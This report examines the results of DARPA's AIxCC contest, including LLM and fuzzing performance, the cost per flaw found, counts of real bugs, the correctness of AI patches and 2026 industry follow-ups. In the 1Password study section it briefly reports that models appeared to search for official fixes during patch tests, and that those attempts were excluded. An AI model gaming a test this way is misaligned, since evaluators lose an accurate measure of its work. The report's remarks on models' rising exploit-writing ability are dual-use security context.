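To judge how hard the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary tools on all 63. To find flaws, they used parallel fuzzing with no LLM. They gave each harness known to contain a flaw 16 processor cores for up to six hours, repeated this three times, and counted any flaw triggered at least once. Fuzzing triggered 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats and many of the flaws make a program hang or run out of memory.

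The researchers tried two simple agents for patching. MultiRetrieval, an agent from Atlantis, fixed 31 flaws, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, fixed 33. Between them they fixed 36 different flaws. The researchers ran MultiRetrieval on a February 2025 model that the finalists could also have used. Claude Code needed a slightly later version because the older ones were no longer available.

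The conditions were much easier than in the contest. The fuzzers ran only on harnesses that led to a flaw, and the agents received a working PoV and crash report for each flaw. Neither had to share resources among several projects or decide what to submit. So these results do not show that a fuzzer and a coding agent would have matched the finalists. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system applying such tools reliably would have placed in the top three. That is plausible given how many points went unclaimed late in the round, but nobody has tested it, and most finalists found reliability the hardest part.

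The agents' patches were often wrong in ways that automatic tests missed. Two experts reviewed the patches that had passed every test and rejected 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 and 20 of Claude Code's 53 as semantically incorrect. To fix an endless loop, an agent would sometimes just add a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colors along the edges of pictures. The best finalists had only about a fifth or less of their patches judged wrong, although they could hold back patches they doubted.

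The finalists found 54 flaws, including 22 (about 40%) that the fuzzing runs had missed. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where a system could read the proposed change and reason about what it might break. Others needed an input that would survive decompression or match a complicated text pattern, which random changes rarely produce.

Zhang and colleagues credit LLMs with most of this gain. Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain added little besides LLMs to basic fuzzing, and each found several flaws that fuzzing alone had not. In the delta scans, the two teams that used directed fuzzing, an older technique for steering a fuzzer toward particular code, found no flaws that the other teams could not. The evidence is good, but the figure of 22 is uncertain because longer fuzzing runs or better starting inputs might have triggered some of those flaws.

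Teams could still find many vulnerabilities by fuzzing. 42-b3yond-6ug, which used LLMs only to assist its search, proved 41 vulnerabilities, almost as many as Team Atlanta. It spent $1,100 on LLMs in the whole round, compared with Team Atlanta's $29,400.

Patching depended much more on LLMs. Every finalist used them to write its patches, and patches and bundles made up 78% of Team Atlanta's points before the penalty. But all the finalists and both simple agents failed to patch the same seven Java flaws. Four of these were endless loops, which are hard for an agent to patch because a program that hangs leaves no clear record of where it went wrong.

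Much of the rest of the outcome depended on engineering. The two simple agents fixed nine flaws that no finalist had patched. In one case, MultiRetrieval fixed a Wireshark flaw in the laboratory, though Atlantis, which contained the same agent, had failed to fix it in the final. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw, and compiling Wireshark took most of that time.

LLMs therefore did nearly all of the patching and made many of the harder discoveries, while older tools could trigger about half of the flaws, mostly in C. Reliable engineering explains more of the gap between first and second place than either LLMs or older tools do. Measuring each technique's contribution more exactly would require running each one separately on the same platform with equal resources, which Zhang and colleagues did not attempt. This is difficult with the released systems because each was written for the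 contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *OSS-CRS*).

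## Officials' claims for AI in cyber defense, and the evidence

### What $152 bought

Kathleen Fisher, whose office at DARPA was responsible for AIxCC, said on DARPA's podcast in September 2025 that each successful task had cost about $152, which she called "super, super cheap" compared with a person's time. DARPA's announcement of the winners had compared the same figure with bug bounties, the rewards software owners pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

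Carney's slides define a success as a PoV, a patch, a SARIF judgment or a bundle, so one team could have four successes on a single flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and LLMs in the scored round. At $152 per success, that implies about 2,360 successes, although the systems found only 54 of the inserted flaws.

The number is too large to come only from several teams finding the same flaw. After removing duplicates, Zhang and colleagues list 590 submissions, of which about 430 were correct. Most of the successes beyond those 430 were probably repeat PoVs for flaws that the same team had already proved. Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 PoVs for one flaw before it crashed.

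The cost per distinct flaw is more useful to anyone deciding whether to run such a system. These figures divide spending in the scored round by the number of flaws found and, separately, by the number of flaws patched or correct patches submitted:

| | Spending | Flaws found | Cost per flaw found | Patched | Cost per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven teams | $359,000 | 54 | $6,600 | 43 | $8,300 |
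| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 43 | $2,400 | 31 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 28 | $1,400 | 19 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $31,800 | 34 | $940 | 20 | $1,600 |

Both cost columns use a team's whole spending, so adding them would count the money twice. The top row is higher than any one user would pay, because seven systems searched the same code and often found the same flaws. The single-team rows are a better guide, at roughly 6 to 20 times Fisher's figure. Carney said on OpenSSF's podcast that computing costs were "tens to hundreds of dollars" per vulnerability found or patch produced. If each distinct flaw is counted once, that range fits only the cheapest teams' costs for finding flaws.

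A price of $2,000 or $3,000 per patched flaw may still be a bargain, but Fisher's comparison with human work is untested because the organizers did not pay experts to find and fix the same flaws. Bug bounties are a weak substitute for that test, since they pay for a report and usually leave the owner to write the patch. The totals also exclude the teams' two years of development and the organizers' work preparing the projects.

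### Three counts of the real bugs

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. At the award ceremony, DARPA counted 18 of them, 6 in C and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches, all for Java. Fisher later described all 18 as zero-days, but maintainers had found and fixed one of them in parallel. That flaw was in systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux machines.

Zhang and colleagues count 25 bugs, 10 in C and 15 in Java, across ten projects, and report that the systems patched 12 of them. Woeste, whose organization, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), oversaw how the bugs were reported to maintainers, counts 27. The security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27.

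The counts probably differ because people made them at different times and for different purposes. DARPA made a first tally while disclosure was still under way. Zhang and colleagues later used the organizers' database to count distinct vulnerabilities, while Woeste counted issues that engineers could reproduce. Deciding whether two crashes have the same cause is often a judgment call, and more than half of the 25 are in two Java libraries, PDFBox and POI. The organizers had also built a few challenges around genuine bugs that they had found or taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz results, which made it harder to separate planted flaws from real ones. None of the three accounts reconciles its number with the others.

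Woeste gives several reasons why maintainers did not consider every reproducible bug a security problem. Some projects had changed the code before the engineers got to the bug, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one issue that its project had not yet fixed. Other findings fell outside a project's threat model, its statement of which attacks it tries to resist. POI tells users to expect any type of exception when they process documents, so it does not count a file that merely causes one as a vulnerability. Many of the Java findings were similar cases in which a program ran out of memory or stack space.

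Woeste names six affected projects, and POI and PDFBox are not among them. Those six account for only 10 of the 25 flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list. She may have left out projects where the findings did not qualify as security problems, though she does not say so. If that is why they are missing, the number of real vulnerabilities is much smaller than any of the three totals. She recommends that the systems read a project's documentation before reporting anything to that project.

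### "No excuse" not to use the tools

Carney told developers at the end of the award ceremony that they could use the tools right away and that there was "no excuse not to use this flavor of automation". All seven teams released their code, and Trail of Bits added a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. But seven months later, Chin and colleagues described the seven competition systems as "largely unusable outside their original teams". Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage. Four teams had published a standalone version or a guide to running their system locally.

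Chin and colleagues, several of them from Team Atlanta, offered a remedy called OSS-CRS, a framework for running such systems on an ordinary machine. Their experience suggests the obstacle was real but modest. Moving each of Atlantis's three bug finders to the framework took between one and a little over four person-days. On a single 32-core machine, the ported system found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high severity, in eight projects. Woeste later put the total at 25 vulnerabilities, nine of them fixed, in 16 projects. The framework still requires a project to have an OSS-Fuzz setup with at least one harness, so Carney's invitation was premature for many maintainers and still is for those whose projects lack that setup.

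To close this gap, DARPA and ARPA-H offered the finalists $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, for finding and fixing flaws in software that critical infrastructure relies on. By the time the program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. They earned $830,000, leaving about two-fifths of the money unclaimed. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of $10,000 per project, but the payout equals exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, so the agencies probably paid for each vulnerability.

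Some teams have continued their work without the prize. Woeste reports that All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain's system has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. 42-b3yond-6ug has found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components. These results are better evidence of usefulness than the contest score, because maintainers had to accept the fixes. Theori sells its system under the name Xint, while Trail of Bits has decided not to commercialize Buttercup.

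Operators of critical infrastructure have been much slower than open-source projects to adopt these tools. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. A better model would not remove these obstacles, because none of them concerns the quality of the technology.

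### Hospitals and ransomware

Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H made the most ambitious prediction, saying on DARPA's podcast that the results could help bring about a reality in which "ransomware attacks across hospitals become a thing of the past". Ransomware locks an organization's data until the organization pays. Roberts gave no date and no way to measure progress.

The closest thing to a test of these claims is a project by Trail of Bits and the Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. Cybersecurity Dive calls it the biggest success so far with infrastructure. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits says the project has fixed many vulnerabilities, with help from health care providers and their suppliers. But Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system, because the devices' software usually comes as binary code and AIxCC's systems worked from source code.

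Fixing devices would also solve only part of the problem. Attackers can get into a hospital with stolen passwords, which no software patch prevents. Infrastructure operators often run customized equipment that they struggle to test patches on and sometimes cannot patch at all. Roberts's hope therefore depends mostly on things that AIxCC did not try to change.

### Whether the patches are right

Carney said on the podcast that "patching is where we really change the game". Later studies support this claim on speed and price, but much less on correctness. Jeff Diecks, who managed OpenSSF's work on AIxCC, reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found 20% to 40% of them semantically incorrect. Combining patches from several systems and selecting the most promising did at least as well as the best single system but still left errors.

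Checking patches also costs more than generating them. When Zhang and colleagues tested two simple patching agents after the contest, LLM use cost $341 in total, while reviewing the 110 patches that passed the automatic tests took two person-weeks.

A harder test came from the password-manager company 1Password. As 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, its researchers chose six recently disclosed flaws whose proper fixes touched several parts of a program. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches and excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official fix. The rest came out as follows:

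| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. Accurate guidance about the flaw and its fix raised the share of clean fixes only to 31%, and wrong guidance cut it to 15%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3, including automatic validation. At a 26% success rate, that is roughly $10 per clean fix, assuming someone can tell which patches are clean.

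*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) selected for difficulty and used some deliberately misleading prompts, so its 26% is not a general success rate. It also relied on the two models to grade the patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that, by the paper's own account, this grading missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. If so, the numbers are unreliable, and the true share of clean fixes would be lower. In a smaller test of five models on 20 real vulnerabilities by giovannigatti (2026), the best model fixed 50%.

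Carney said that in the follow-up program, some contest teams had suggested patches nearly identical to the ones that maintainers then adopted. That is plausible despite the studies' less favorable results, since a system can save maintainers time even if it makes too many mistakes to work unsupervised.

### Defenders and attackers

In May 2026 Perri Adams, who designed AIxCC, appeared on the Security Conversations episode *Perri Adams on Proof Engines, LLMs, and the New Era*. One segment, on why the technology is "bigger for defense than for offense", takes that phrase as its title. The episode also covers proof engines, which check mathematically whether software meets a specification, and the case for building security checks into AI coding tools. Such checks would favor defenders, because developers could remove flaws before anyone outside had seen the code. Brown argues that cheap automation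 should also help defenders because they have more work to do, since they have to protect everything all the time while an attacker has to succeed only once.

The usual reply is that attackers can use the same tools, as Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive. The contest systems are public, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the systems' designs could help people build malicious tools.

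AI companies' own tests show how quickly models have become better at attacking software. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.6 model wrote working code to exploit known Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 181 times when the company reran the experiment. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly, but withholding it delayed wider access to similar capabilities for only a limited time. In September 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that another developer's model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 4% of trials on a set of exploitation tasks that earlier models had always failed, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview (quoted in Willison, 2026).

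The patching studies suggest that the balance differs among defenders, who have to write a correct patch and get users to install it. Adams's case is strongest for companies that control their own code and update it automatically, because they can do both quickly. It is weakest for hospitals and utilities, which may keep running the old version long after a patch has made the flaw public.

### The AI companies' systems in 2026

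AIxCC's methods have also spread to the companies that supplied the contest. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, joined Microsoft with several teammates and now runs a security research group there. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, he says that AIxCC influenced everything the group has done. Its main product, codenamed MDASH, uses more than 100 specialized agents, each looking for one type of flaw, alongside a general model that catches more than half of the bugs. Other agents then debate each finding. One plays a developer who insists that the behavior is documented and intended, an objection much like the one in POI's documentation. MDASH then tries to produce a PoV, as the AIxCC systems did. Microsoft's developers run it on their code before some releases.

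Anthropic and OpenAI have put more effort into getting patches accepted, Anthropic through Project Glasswing. In a May 2026 update quoted by 1Password, Anthropic wrote that progress had been limited by finding flaws but was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a program the company started with Trail of Bits in June, in which security engineers review the AI models' findings to spare maintainers extra work.

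The largest result came on November 4, 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that an automated pipeline validated 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel in a single run and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. In AIxCC's semifinal two years earlier, only one team had found a flaw in the kernel. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability and notes that OpenAI used an unreleased model. A third of the 948 were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. Leaving those out raises the cost to about $1,900 per flaw.

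These numbers cast some doubt on the finalists' claim that their tools are far cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 using Claude to search its code and get little of value. The finalists' software is free, but most of it calls the same companies' models, so any savings come from using those models sparingly. In the final, the top three teams spent between $940 and $2,400 per flaw found, about the same as OpenAI spent on the kernel.

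The finalists' tools are cheaper to try. Chin and colleagues capped LLM spending at $50 per run and allowed a day for each project. If they ran each of the eight projects once, the 10 bugs cost at most $400 in LLM use, plus a machine and the time to review the results. A small project could afford that, but not $1.2 million. However, the bugs were fewer and mostly less severe, so it is not yet proven that the finalists' tools cost less per serious flaw. That comparison could look quite different if both kinds of system searched the same code.
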